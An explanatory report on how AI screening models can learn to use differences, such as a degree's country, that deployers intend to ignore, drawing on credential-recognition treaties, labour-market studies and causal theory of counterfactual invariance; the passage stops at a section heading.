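# How AI models can learn which surface differences their principals intend to treat as equivalent

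## What it means for two inputs to count as the same

Organisations now give many routine judgements to large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. A model may sort job applications, mark essays, or pick the better of two answers. The people and organisations a model acts for are its principals, and the main example is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use. Principals often want some difference between two inputs to have no effect on the result, but the model may learn from examples produced by people who let that difference affect their judgements.

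Suppose a company screens job applications with a model and has declared recognised foreign degrees equal to domestic ones. Among past applicants with the same score on its entrance test, however, recruiters shortlisted 60% of those with a domestic degree and 40% of those with a foreign one. (These numbers are invented, as are all later ones about this company.) Suppose also that the two groups are the same size and that someone trains a model to reproduce those decisions. A model that shortlists every applicant with a domestic degree and rejects every applicant with a foreign one matches 60% of the decisions, while a model that ignores where the degree comes from can match only 50%. Ordinary training favours agreement with the examples, so it pushes the model to use the feature the company wanted it to disregard, and it can turn the recruiters' 60–40 tendency into a rule that rejects every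 foreign degree.

### Sameness for a purpose

For this company, the origin of the degree is a surface difference, meaning one that should not affect the model's judgement. The company's decision to count the two kinds of degree as the same is an intended equivalence. Mathematicians define this kind of sameness exactly with an equivalence relation, which sorts things into groups whose members all count as the same. If x ~ x′ means "x and x′ are equivalent", the relation must satisfy three conditions: x ~ x for every x; if x ~ x′, then x′ ~ x; and if x ~ x′ and x′ ~ x″, then x ~ x″.

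Under that last condition, if the company wants to treat test scores one point apart as the same, it has to treat all scores as the same, because 70 counts as 71, 71 as 72, and so on up the scale. Being "close enough" is therefore not an equivalence relation. Being in the same band of scores is one, but two scores a point apart then count as different if they fall on either side of a boundary.

Two inputs also count as the same only for a particular purpose. A law degree from Lyon may count the same as one from Leeds when the company hires a data analyst, but not when it hires someone to argue cases in an English court. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides everything a candidate might possess (skills, degrees, name, hobbies) into attributes that are relevant or irrelevant to a given job, and defines two candidates as equally qualified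 for that job if their relevant attributes are identical. A foreign degree and a domestic one are not identical attributes, so the company also has to declare that they count as the same, much as an authority does when it recognises a foreign credential for a stated purpose.

Once the relation is in place, it is easy to state what the company wants from its model. Call the model f, and its output for an application f(x). The model is invariant if f(x) = f(x′) whenever x ~ x′. (Counterfactual invariance, a stricter relative from causal theory, compares an input with what that same input would have been had one feature been different.)

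### Why past data may treat equals differently

A gap of 60 to 40 can come about in several ways, and the files look the same in each case.

The recruiters may have been biased. Suppose 60% of each group deserved a place on the shortlist, but recruiters wrongly rejected one in three of the deserving applicants with foreign degrees, leaving 40% of that group shortlisted. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) models this as a process that flips some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. Its example is a résumé-scoring system that learns from a biased hiring manager's old scores.

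Or the recruiters may have been fair and the records skewed. Suppose 54 of 90 foreign-degree applicants made the shortlist, again 60%, but another office then took 30 of the successful files. The remaining records show 24 successes out of 60, or 40%. Statisticians call it selection when a case's outcome affects whether it enters the sample. Confounding, where a third factor drives both the feature and the outcome, can produce the same gap. Suppose the company shortlists 70% of applicants in a good year and 30% in a lean one, whatever their degree. If three quarters of the domestic-degree applicants applied in the good year and three quarters of the foreign-degree applicants in the lean one, the overall rates are 60% for domestic degrees and 40% for foreign ones.

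In real hiring data, such factors often vary together. *Why Do Skilled Immigrants Struggle in the Labor Market?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, describes the economist Philip Oreopoulos's work on Canadian employers. Applicants with English names and Canadian education and experience received interview requests 16% of the time, against 5% for those with Chinese, Indian or Pakistani names and foreign education and experience. Among résumés that listed four to six years of Canadian experience, the country of the degree made no difference, so the overall gap does not seem to be simply a penalty on foreign degrees.

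In the remaining case, the feature does predict the outcome, but the principal has decided not to use it. Perhaps the company shortlists people who are likely to stay for two years, and fewer foreign graduates stay that long because their visas run out. The company may still refuse to hold that against them.

A 2004 European Union directive required insurers to stop charging men and women different premiums, but it let member states keep the differences where reliable data showed sex to be a determining factor in the risk. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck out that exemption with effect from 21 December 2012. The Council of the European Union had doubted whether men and women were in comparable situations, since their levels of insured risk may differ. The Court answered that comparability depends on the purpose of the measure that draws the distinction,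 and the directive's purpose was unisex pricing, so the exemption could be struck out without anyone showing that the statistics were wrong.

Whether the company's intention conflicts with accuracy depends on what the model's answers have to match. When they are measured against the old files, ignoring the degree's origin always appears to lower accuracy. The result can differ when they are measured against what the company is really trying to find out. If 60% of both groups deserved a place and the gap came from bias or missing records, a model that says "yes" to everyone at this test score is right 60% of the time, while a model that rejects foreign degrees is right only 50% of the time. This reverses the ranking from the old files, so the intention and accuracy agree. In the confounded case, a model that knows the year gains nothing from also knowing the degree's origin. If nobody recorded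 the year, the degree still works as a stand-in for it, but only as long as the two groups keep applying in different years. When foreign graduates really do leave sooner, ignoring the origin lowers the model's accuracy from 60% to 50%, and the company has to accept that loss as a consequence of its decision.

Blum and Stangl prove a more general version of the happy outcome. They train a classifier on biased data and require that deserving members of both groups have the same chance of a "yes". Under stated conditions, the classifier that meets this requirement with the lowest error on the biased data is also the best possible one on the clean data. This holds for biased labels, missing positive examples, or both. The classifiers may still use group membership, so the result concerns equal error rates, not strict invariance. It also assumes that the true rate of positive cases is the same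 in both groups, which rules out the insurance case. Someone has to know from outside the data that this assumption holds.

### Identical data, opposite intentions

Suppose a second company holds exactly the same files as the first. It hires people to deal with local regulators, thinks a domestic degree matters for that work, and wants the model to distinguish domestic degrees from foreign ones. A training procedure given the same data produces the same model, apart from random choices during training. But the first company needs f(x) = f(x′) and the second needs f(x) ≠ f(x′), so no single model can serve both. Collecting more data of the same kind will not help, because both companies would collect the same examples.

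Governments make opposite choices of this sort. The Consumer Federation of America reports in *Montana Auto Insurers Often Charge Women More Since State Repealed Ban* (2022) that Montana repealed its ban on sex-based insurance pricing in 2021, while California, Massachusetts and several other states had bans. An insurer with one national file of claims may therefore use sex to set prices in one state but not in another. Montana's insurance commissioner defended the repeal as a way to match prices more accurately to risk. The federation, an advocacy group that opposed the repeal, asked four insurers for quotes and found that two charged 40-year-old women more, one charged men more and one made no distinction. It concluded that sex is not a reliable guide to risk. Quotes from four companies with different customers can't settle that, but the dispute shows that people may disagree even about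 whether a feature is predictive.

Machine-learning researchers usually call this the problem of spurious correlations, which are patterns that help prediction in the training data but that someone thinks the model should not use. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) leave each analyst to judge whether a dependence is spurious for a particular use. Bell and Wang (2024) reach a similar view from a survey of the field's papers in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. The stock example is a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the grass or sand behind them. Infinitely many functions fit any fixed set of training photographs perfectly, and only the developer's intention makes the background the wrong thing to use.

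Ordinary tests also don't reveal which of those functions a model has learned. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes three models that gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data while relying on different visual clues. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that even an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, the number that starts off a training run's random choices, can change how a model behaves under stress tests while leaving its ordinary test performance intact. *ZIN* (2022) proves that the same distribution of data can come from two different processes that differ in which features are stable and which are spurious. So the difficulty remains even for a principal who only wants the model to use whatever is stably connected with the outcome.

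### Two ways to fail

A model can react to a difference that should not count, or ignore one that should. The Court in *Test-Achats* addressed both errors through the principle of equal treatment, which forbids treating comparable situations differently or different situations the same way unless there is an objective justification. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes both errors in image classifiers. The networks were too sensitive to irrelevant changes, and so insensitive to relevant ones that the researchers could alter what almost any image depicted without changing the network's internal activity.

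Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, measured the oversensitive kind of failure. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and presented each one's qualifications in several ways: padded with redundant phrases, turned from bullet points into paragraphs, polished in the style of AI writing, or scrambled as if by a faulty file conversion. Small open models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores of pairs of candidates. Changing the presentation changed which candidate came out ahead in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. Some pairs were equally qualified, so a slight change in scores was enough to change their order, and the figures therefore don't translate directly into wrong decisions. With a simple keyword-matching formula, the result changed only 4%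 of the time, partly because the rewrites kept many of the key phrases. However, the formula picked the stronger candidate less than half the time. Stability alone doesn't make a screener accurate, since a model that gives every applicant the same score is perfectly stable.

For that reason, Castleman and colleagues tested both failures together. They gave models from 2025 and earlier pairs of résumés. In some pairs, one candidate had extra relevant qualifications. In others, the résumés differed only in wording and in signals of race or gender. The models could decline to choose, which was the right answer when the candidates were equal. On software engineering jobs, Google's Gemma 3 12B found the better candidate in 96% of the unequal pairs but declined to choose in only 37% of the equal ones. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had the opposite problem. It declined in 96% of the equal pairs but also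 in about a quarter of the unequal ones, so it found the better candidate only 72% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 94% and 98% on the two measures, so a model can do well on both, at least on synthetic résumés whose differences are this clear. Even GPT-5 did worse when the candidates differed by a single qualification.

A deployer therefore wants selective invariance, meaning that the model ignores a feature where it should not count and still uses it where it should. Much of the research on fairness has looked only at whether models ignore such features. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between social groups as a fault. A model could pass such a test and still be wrong about, for example, the American military draft, which applies to men and not to women. Two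 models with nearly perfect scores on popular fairness tests rarely scored above 75% when the questions required them to recognise legitimate differences as well.

### Where training lets the difference in

A language model first learns to predict text. It receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. If p is the probability the model gave to that token, the penalty is −log p, which is small when p is close to 1. Suppose the writers of the training text expressed doubt more often after mentioning a foreign degree than after mentioning a domestic one. A model that assigns a higher probability to doubt in the same places gets a lower penalty, so it can learn this pattern without anyone intending it. At this stage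 the model also learns facts that help it tell when a difference is real, such as which professions require a local licence.

Next, people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred response higher. Under the usual formula, the probability that people prefer response A to response B depends only on A's score minus B's. In the last step, called reinforcement learning, the language model produces many responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

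The people who choose between responses can introduce unwanted differences. If they prefer a warm answer for one kind of applicant and a brisk one for another, the reward model will learn to score accordingly. A less obvious problem is that the formula compares only responses to the same prompt, so adding ten points to every score under one prompt has no effect. The procedure never checks whether the applicant with the foreign degree got as good an answer as the applicant with the domestic one. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, found that standard reinforcement learning raised the overall quality of a model's responses but also widened the differences in quality between demographic groups.

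A deployer may add a round of training on its own records, which puts the 60–40 files directly into the training data. The decision to treat the degrees as equal has to reach the model some other way.

Institutions that recognise foreign credentials have long had to state which differences are large enough to justify a refusal. Causal theory describes what a learner can infer from data about a feature's role, and under which assumptions. Experiments that change only the stated author of a text measure how much that label affects the verdict of an LLM evaluator, a language model that scores or compares other texts. Audits of simulated peer review and hiring measure the effects of credentials and affiliations in the same way. Studies of human judgement record which differences people think matter, and whether models make the same distinctions. Some researchers change the model's input rather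 than the model, by adding an instruction, hiding a label or asking for a second look. Others train models to give the same answer to paired inputs, or change the reward so that a model scores lower when it treats them differently.

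## The record of institutions that recognise credentials

Universities, ministries and professional bodies faced the company's problem long before anyone could train a model. An official who reads a foreign diploma has to decide which of its differences from the local one should count. European governments have been writing treaties about that decision since 1953, and they have changed their minds about what kind of rule works.

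### From equivalence to recognition

The early treaties provided for equivalence and used the word in their titles. A 1953 convention covered the equivalence of diplomas for university entrance, and a 1956 convention covered the equivalence of periods of study. The 1956 convention dealt specifically with modern languages, because most visiting students had gone abroad to learn them. Officials often compared two curricula in detail, down to lists of the material each student had studied. This was manageable while most universities were traditional state institutions and few students crossed borders.

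By the 1990s this approach was working poorly. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on the Recognition of Qualifications* (1997) describes the spread of shorter vocational programmes, the growth of private institutions and the arrival of many new member states. The old treaties assumed that national systems of higher education were essentially equivalent, which was true of fewer and fewer of them. Officials had already begun to compare qualifications more broadly and to call the result recognition. Drafters of international rules had begun to set out procedures and criteria for deciding whether to recognise a qualification, instead of listing the degrees that countries must accept.

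The *Convention on the Recognition of Qualifications concerning Higher Education* (1997), usually called the Lisbon Recognition Convention, wrote this change into law. The Council of Europe drew it up jointly with UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and culture. The convention defines recognition as a formal acknowledgement of a foreign qualification's value "with a view to access to educational and/or employment activities". An authority that recognises a degree therefore states what the holder may now do, such as apply for a doctorate or use a title, without claiming that the degree's content matches that of a local one.

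### How a decision runs under the Lisbon Convention

Suppose a student finished school in a country where it lasts twelve years and applies to a university in a country where it lasts thirteen. Both countries belong to the Convention.

Her case must go to a body with the legal power to decide it, which may be a ministry, an agency, a professional association or the university itself, depending on the country. The Convention calls this body the competent recognition authority. According to the Council of Europe's commentary, "competent" refers to the body's legal power rather than its knowledge of foreign schools. The Convention directly binds a central government that makes these decisions, but if universities decide for themselves, the government only has to send them the text and do what it can to encourage them to follow it.

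The student supplies information about her diploma in good faith, and her old school must answer reasonable requests for more. The authority must then accept the diploma as giving access to higher education unless it can show a substantial difference between the two countries' general entry requirements.

The commentary discourages officials from simply comparing lengths of study, so the missing thirteenth year counts against her only if it substantially changed what she learned. Officials may also object to a specialised technical education in place of a general one, the absence of particular subjects, or a programme that mainly prepared pupils for work. But many differences of these kinds are too small to count.

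The authority bears the burden of proof. The applicant has to provide the facts but does not have to prove that her diploma meets the local standard, so the authority should recognise it if the evidence leaves the question open. However, the commentary says that countries may withhold recognition when another country provides no information about an institution that claims to belong to its system. The drafters accepted that this could hurt students of serious private institutions.

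The authority doesn't have to justify a favourable decision, but if it refuses, it must give its reasons, tell the applicant how she could obtain recognition later, and let her appeal. It must also decide within a time limit set beforehand.

An applicant whose foreign diploma is recognised joins the pool of qualified candidates, but she is not guaranteed a place. A selective university may still choose among those candidates. It may also require physics for an engineering course, or enough of the teaching language to follow lectures, but it is not allowed to exclude her merely because her diploma is foreign.

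The test is much the same for university degrees, but the Council of Europe adds that a difference must be relevant as well as substantial. An authority can't refuse recognition for reasons unrelated to the qualification or to the purpose for which someone wants it recognised. For example, a gap in laboratory training could justify keeping a graduate out of a chemistry doctorate, but it would be a poor reason to stop her using her title.

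The Convention never defines "substantial", and its commentary leaves it to the authority to decide what is relevant. An official who dislikes foreign degrees therefore has some room to find fault with them. The drafters saw part of this problem and asked for guidelines on periods of study, where substantial differences are especially hard to show. They also warned that too strict a view of course content could discourage students from moving.

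### Centres, levels and ways to make up a gap

No official can know every school system, so each member state must appoint a national information centre. These centres form the ENIC network, which the Council of Europe and UNESCO set up in 1994. They work closely with the European Union's NARIC network. The centres advise universities, employers and applicants, and in some countries they also decide whether to recognise a qualification. Many graduates now also receive a Diploma Supplement, which explains what the qualification contains without changing its status.

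The European Qualifications Framework gives officials a common scale of eight levels, which describe what people at each level should know, what they should be able to do and how independently they should be able to work. Countries match their own qualifications to these levels. A bachelor's degree is usually at level 6, a master's at level 7 and a doctorate at level 8. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Subsidiary Text to the Convention* (2013) accompanies a recommendation on using such frameworks in recognition decisions. Two qualifications at the same level are not necessarily equivalent. For example, hospitals would not treat a history degree as the same as a nursing degree, even though both can be at level 6.

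Regulated professions, which people may enter only with a particular qualification, have their own rules, which in the European Union come mainly from Directive 2005/36/EC. For doctors, nurses and a few other professions, EU law sets minimum training standards, and member states then recognise one another's qualifications automatically. For most others, the host country may require a compensation measure if the applicant's training differed substantially from its own. The measure is either an aptitude test or an adaptation period of up to three years' supervised practice. The applicant normally chooses between them, but the host country may choose for professions that depend on precise knowledge of national law. Before imposing either, the host country must consider whether the applicant's experience already makes up for the missing training.

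UNESCO's members agreed on a worldwide treaty in 2019. Its text, as printed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Global Convention on the Recognition of Qualifications concerning Higher Education* (2025), keeps Lisbon's presumption and defines a substantial difference as one that "would most likely prevent the applicant from succeeding in a desired activity", such as further study or a job. An authority comparing two diplomas therefore has to predict whether the applicant would succeed, and someone could later check that prediction. The treaty also introduces partial recognition, under which an authority that finds a substantial difference must look into whether it can still recognise part of the qualification.

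The Global Convention took effect on 5 March 2023, and Slovenia became its 41st party by ratifying it on 26 May 2026, according to *UNESCO's Conventions on the Recognition of Qualifications Concerning Higher Education*, a page kept by Japan's information centre, NIC-Japan. The Lisbon Convention had 57 parties on the same date. Much of the practical guidance for the Global Convention is still in draft. UNESCO (2026) reported in February that working groups had met to draft two sets of guidelines and that its staff were helping with a third, on refugees. BUILA's *Uzbekistan joins UNESCO convention on qualifications amid focus on quality* gives June 2027 as the planned date for adopting the guidelines. A revised convention for the Arab states came into force in April 2026, and in November a UNESCO conference in Doha called for a regional framework, as The Peninsula's *Arab higher education conference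 recommends regional framework for academic recognition* (2026) reports.

### An equivalence that outcomes contradicted

The treaties govern how authorities decide, and the United States has in effect run a long test of whether one declared equivalence holds up afterwards. People who leave high school without graduating can take the General Educational Development (GED) exam and receive a certificate that counts as equivalent to a diploma. The exam began in 1942 as a way to credit soldiers for what they had learned in service. By 1963 every state was using it for civilians, and by 1987 it accounted for about 14% of new high-school credentials.

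Researchers linked to the American Council on Education, which ran the GED exam, argued in 1982 that people who passed should count as high school graduates for admissions, military service, licensing and employment. This claim is much broader than any that an authority makes about a degree under the Lisbon Recognition Convention. Their evidence came from the exam itself, on which certificate holders did at least as well as graduating pupils.

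*The Nonequivalence of High School Equivalents* (Cameron and Heckman, 1991) found a flaw in that comparison. The graduating pupils included some who would have failed the test, while the certificate holders had all passed it. Even if the two groups had been equally able to begin with, removing everyone below the pass mark from only one would have raised that group's average.

The two economists used data on men from a national survey that followed young Americans over time. On the armed forces' aptitude test, graduates averaged 75.8, certificate holders 64.7 and dropouts without a certificate 45.5. The certificate holders were clearly more able than the other dropouts but did not clearly earn more. At 25, their average hourly pay was about 5% higher than that of the other dropouts, a difference small enough to be due to chance, while graduates earned about 17% more than certificate holders.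 At 28, the gaps were roughly 12% and 21%, but the sample at that age included only 46 certificate holders with jobs, which could have been too few to detect a real benefit of moderate size.

In the version they published in 1993, Cameron and Heckman concluded that years of schooling explained the remaining differences between the groups. The certificate helped people only by giving them access to college and training. Economists later found that its value varied with the skills people had when they dropped out, so an average effect near zero may hide gains for some.

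Pay is an imperfect measure of ability to do a job, because employers set it. In a Milwaukee study that Cameron and Heckman cite, 48% of firms preferred ordinary graduates to certificate holders and the rest had no preference. Certificate holders' low pay could partly reflect this distrust of the certificate. Other results are harder to explain that way. At the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, 31% of certificate holders completed four semesters, against 41% of students from the bottom fifth of their high-school classes and 62% of those from the top half. The US Army had once accepted the two credentials as equal, but by 1982 it required certificate holders to reach the 31st percentile on its aptitude test and graduates only the 16th, because it judged that certificate holders would otherwise struggle to finish basic training.

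So the rules let certificate holders enter programmes that required a diploma, but the certificate was not equivalent to a diploma for every purpose. Anyone who treated the two as equivalent when predicting who would finish college or basic training would have been badly wrong.

### What employers do with foreign credentials

Employers can also disregard an official equivalence, or respond to something else on the résumé. When Oreopoulos ran his résumé experiment in Canada, the country's immigration points system gave a bachelor's degree the same credit wherever it came from. He sent 12,910 invented résumés in reply to 3,225 job advertisements, mostly in Toronto. Each employer usually received four, with the candidates' details assigned at random. This table shows the share of résumés that led to a callback as he changed one more feature at a time.

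| Name | Degree | Work experience | Callback rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Canadian | Canadian | 15.7% |
| Chinese, Indian or Pakistani | Canadian | Canadian | 11.3% |
| Chinese, Indian or Pakistani | Foreign | Canadian | 11.0% |
| Chinese, Indian or Pakistani | Foreign | Mostly foreign | 8.5% |
| Chinese, Indian or Pakistani | Foreign | All foreign | 6.0% |

The foreign degree accounts for 0.3 percentage points of the fall, the name for 4.4 and the experience for 5.0. An employer who followed a rule to treat foreign degrees as equal would therefore have removed almost none of the gap. The drop for foreign experience also appeared when the job description and company name stayed the same and only the city changed, for instance from Toronto to Mumbai. But applicants with British experience did not do significantly worse than Canadians, so being foreign was not enough alone to put employers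 off.

Oreopoulos contacted 300 recruiters. Only 29 replied, and they mostly blamed worries about language. But listing fluent English and French helped only some kinds of applicant.

Oreopoulos also tested whether accreditation would help applicants with foreign degrees. Some of their résumés listed an accreditation from a "Canada International Skills Certification Board", which made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence about recognition than it seems. He had invented the board, so employers had no reason to trust it, and few résumés listed the accreditation, so the estimates were imprecise. Employers also hardly penalised foreign degrees when applicants had Canadian experience, so accreditation could do little to improve those applicants' chances.

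*Occupational Recognition and Immigrant Labor Market Outcomes* (Brücker, Glitz and colleagues, 2021) linked survey answers to administrative records in Germany and followed immigrants month by month before, during and after they applied for official recognition of their credentials. Three years after obtaining recognition, immigrants earned 19.8% more than the comparison group and were 24.5 percentage points more likely to have a job. Some of the gain may have another cause, because recognition was not assigned at random and people may apply just when they are making other efforts to get ahead. The monthly records help with this problem because they show each person's employment and earnings before applying.

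In a 2018 version of the study, Brücker and colleagues traced most of the extra employment to regulated occupations, where recognition can lift a legal barrier. Once a foreign-trained nurse's credentials are recognised, a hospital may be legally able to hire her, whatever its managers think of her training. Koumenta, Pagliero and Rostam-Afschar (2022), in *Occupational Regulation, Institutions, and Migrants’ Labor Market Outcomes*, found that licensing screens migrants more intensively than voluntary certification does.

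Recognition may even count against an applicant where employers are free to ignore it. *Does recognition of foreign qualifications pay off*, a German thesis, found that full recognition went with better pay and status once people had work. But in an experiment, applicants who enclosed a recognition certificate received fewer interview invitations than those who did not, perhaps because employers expected them to ask for higher pay. In a survey experiment, employers nevertheless said they preferred recognised qualifications. A principal that asks its recruiters, or its model, whether they treat two credentials alike may therefore get an answer that does not match their decisions.

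### What could carry over to a model's instructions

The company's current policy treats recognised foreign degrees as equal to domestic ones. Someone following Lisbon's example would write a longer instruction. It might tell the model to count a degree from any institution on an attached list as equal to a domestic one when judging whether an applicant for the data analyst job meets the degree requirement. The model could make an exception only if the degree lacked the required statistics courses or the job needed a local licence, and it would have to name the exception and quote the line of the application that triggered it.

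The stated purpose limits the equivalence so that it doesn't cover posts where training in local law matters. It also separates access from admission, so an applicant who meets the degree requirement is considered, but the model can still rank her below someone with better work samples.

The default matters most when the application says little. Let q be the probability, given what the model has read, that a difference is substantial. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs R and a wrongful acceptance costs A. Refusing then has an expected cost of (1 − q)R and accepting has one of qA, so refusal is the cheaper choice only when

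q > R / (R + A).

If wrongful refusal and wrongful acceptance are equally bad, the model should refuse when it is more than 50% sure that the difference is real. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad, the model should refuse only when it is more than 75% sure. The Lisbon Recognition Convention gives no such number, and a real authority would be reluctant to state one, but a presumption that puts the burden of proof on the refuser favours a higher threshold. A deployer that says only "treat them equally unless there is a real difference" leaves the model to guess how sure it must be.

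A list of exceptions also lets reviewers check the model's work. They can count how often it used each exception, and check whether it invokes "missing statistics courses" equally often for domestic degrees with the same gap. The list will never be complete, which is why treaty-makers moved towards criteria. A model should probably use listed exceptions for the common cases and a short test, such as the Global Convention's, for the rest, with a person reviewing any refusal that rests on the test alone.

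"No substantial difference" has the same flaw as "close enough" on a scale of test scores, because small differences can add up to a large one. Recognition authorities avoid this by comparing every foreign degree with one fixed reference, the corresponding local qualification. All the degrees that pass count as the same for that purpose, so the result is a proper equivalence relation. If the company instead lets its model compare applicants in pairs, the model may accept each small difference and reach inconsistent verdicts.

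However, a fixed standard brings back a sharp cutoff. A screener that can answer only yes or no must either ignore a gap in a degree or reject the degree because of it. Partial recognition softens the cutoff. The model could accept the degree as meeting the general requirement and report that it does not cover the statistics component. The company could then set a short test, like the aptitude tests in the EU directive.

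### Where the analogy breaks down

Recognition officials can ask for more information, and the applicant's old university has a duty to provide it. But a model that receives one file and returns one score has to judge the claim as written. Forgery makes this worse, and Times Higher Education's *Global cooperation needed to tackle ‘disease’ of fake degrees* (2026) reports that new technologies are making academic fraud more common and more sophisticated. The deployer can build in a step that connects the model to a register of institutions or lets it write to the applicant. Without such a step, a model told to presume in the applicant's favour will do so for forged diplomas too.

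The opposite problem arises when an honest applicant has no documents. For refugees, the Council of Europe suggests provisional recognition based on a sworn statement, or a special examination. It adds that a university may withdraw the place if the statement proves false. All of these measures depend on someone who can follow the case over time, which a model that handles each application separately cannot do by itself.

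Refused applicants can also appeal, whereas someone whom a screening model ranks 200th may never learn that a model read her file. Even where the deployer offers an appeal, the model may give a plausible reason for a refusal that was really caused by some other feature. Officials can do this too, as the mismatch between what German employers said and did suggests, but an appeal body can question an official and compare the answer with earlier decisions. For a model, the more reliable check is to change the suspected feature and see whether the verdict changes, as audits of how LLM evaluators treat credentials do.

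Lisbon's rule that only refusals need reasons also doesn't suit a model that may be too lenient, because a screener that accepts everyone would never have to give a reason. The company would do better to review a random sample of acceptances as well.

The hardest problem is deciding what to do when outcomes contradict the declared equivalence. If analysts with recognised foreign degrees do worse at the company, it cannot tell from the records alone whether the degrees prepared them less well, managers gave them worse assignments, or the screener let through weaker candidates from one group. Depending on the cause, the company might treat the degrees as equal for fewer purposes, add a test for everyone, fix the way it manages people, or keep its policy and accept the difference in performance. A model that revised the equivalence on its own whenever results looked bad would make that choice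 for the company, and might bring back the pattern the policy was meant to remove.

The company can notice the problem only if it keeps the data. Until 1988 the Current Population Survey, the main source of US labour statistics, recorded high-school graduates and certificate holders as one group. Cameron and Heckman found that combining them distorted other results. At age 25, the wage advantage of a four-year college degree over high school appeared to be 21%, but it was 19.6% when they compared college graduates only with ordinary high-school graduates. A company that wants its screener to ignore the origin of a degree can withhold that field from the model, but it should keep the field in its own files.

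## What causal theory says can be learned from data

If a company hides the country of a degree from its screening model, other details in the application may still reveal it, such as a foreign university's name, a thesis in French or marks on an unfamiliar scale. Causal theory treats these details as effects of one feature, the country of the degree, and clarifies how far past application files can help someone build a model that ignores them all.

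### What the input would have been

Let X be the application, Y the outcome the model has to predict, and Z the feature that should not count, here the country of the degree. Veitch and colleagues write X(z) for the input that would have existed if Z had taken the value z and nothing had changed except through Z. They call a model f counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, except perhaps in cases whose total probability is zero.

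This covers more than a change of wording. If an applicant from Lyon had studied in Leeds instead, her marks would be on a British scale, her thesis would be in English, and she might have interned at a different firm. The counterfactual application includes all of these changes. A tester who only replaces "Lyon" with "Leeds" leaves the French marks in place, so a model can pass that test without meeting the definition. For models that write answers instead of giving scores, Demir and colleagues ask only for similar behaviour on the task, because open-ended answers rarely match word for word.

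### Three parts of an input and two causal directions

An application has so many ingredients that nobody could draw a causal diagram of them all. Veitch and colleagues avoid this by sorting the contents of X into three parts:

- The *untouched part* is everything that Z does not affect. The applicant's score on the company's own test belongs here if the country of study made no difference to it.
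- The *irrelevant part* has no causal link with the outcome, although Z may affect it. The layout of a foreign transcript is an example.
- The *mixed part* responds to Z and also has a causal link with the outcome. A domestic course may, for instance, have taught the applicant local data-protection rules that she will need in the job.

A counterfactually invariant model can depend only on the part of the input that Z does not affect. Ordinary training also teaches a model to use the irrelevant part when Z and Y are correlated in the training examples, because any trace of Z then helps to predict Y.

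Sometimes the input causes the outcome, as when shoppers read a product review and then vote on whether it was helpful. In other data the outcome causes the input, as when a viewer decides to give a film four stars and writes a review to match. The company's files fit either description, depending on what the company asks the model to predict. If Y is the recruiter's decision, the application helped cause it, but if Y is a skill the applicant already had, the skill helped shape the application.

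Z and Y can also be associated through confounding or selection. As an example of confounding, books may attract both happier reviews and more generous voters than clothes do. Selection can occur when a dataset is limited to films with at least 100 reviews, which may exclude all but the best horror films.

Veitch and colleagues call an association purely spurious if, given Z and the part of X that Z does not affect, the rest of X adds no information about Y.

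### Patterns that an invariant model must produce

Past records never show the same applicant with both degrees, so we can't check the definition directly. But the causal structure determines how the untouched part can be related to Z. An invariant model uses only that part, so its outputs can be related to Z only in the same ways.

Veitch and colleagues prove what an invariant model must satisfy in three cases, including these two. In one, the application causes the outcome, and a hidden common cause links the outcome with Z. Nothing then connects Z with the untouched part of the application, so an invariant model's outputs must be independent of Z. In another, skill shapes the application, and applicants from one country happen to be more skilled. The untouched part reflects skill, so it differs between the countries, but not among equally skilled applicants. An invariant model's outputs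 must therefore be independent of country among applicants with the same skill.

| How the data arose | Pattern in the model's outputs |
|---|---|
| The outcome causes the input | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |
| The input causes the outcome, possibly with confounding but without selection | f(X) is independent of Z |
| The input causes the outcome, possibly with selection but without confounding, and the association is purely spurious | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |

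Researchers on fairness have names for both patterns. For a yes-or-no model, independence from Z is demographic parity, which means that the model selects the same share of each group:

P(f(X) = 1 | Z = 0) = P(f(X) = 1 | Z = 1).

Independence given Y is equalised odds, which requires equal shares only among people with the same true outcome:

P(f(X) = 1 | Z = 0, Y = y) = P(f(X) = 1 | Z = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

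People often debate which of these criteria is fairer. If the aim is counterfactual invariance, the choice depends on how the data arose.

The theorem suggests a way to train the model. Developers add a penalty to the usual measure of prediction error, so that training minimises

prediction error + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Comparing averages would not be enough. If all the domestic applicants score 0.5, while half the foreign ones score 0.1 and half 0.9, the averages match but the scores clearly do not. MMD therefore considers a whole family of functions of the score, compares each function's average in the two groups, and takes the largest gap. With a suitable family, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

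The marginal penalty is the MMD between the scores of the two groups, so it pushes towards demographic parity. The conditional penalty is the sum of two MMDs between the groups, one among cases with Y = 0 and one among cases with Y = 1, so it pushes towards equalised odds. Neither penalty needs counterfactual pairs, but both need training data that records Z or a good proxy for it.

The theorem also assumes that Z and the untouched part have no common cause of their own. Suppose visa rules admit only people with long work experience. Foreign applicants will then have more experience, though not because they studied abroad. A penalty that removes this difference discards information that an invariant model could have used.

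### Equal shares can force mistakes

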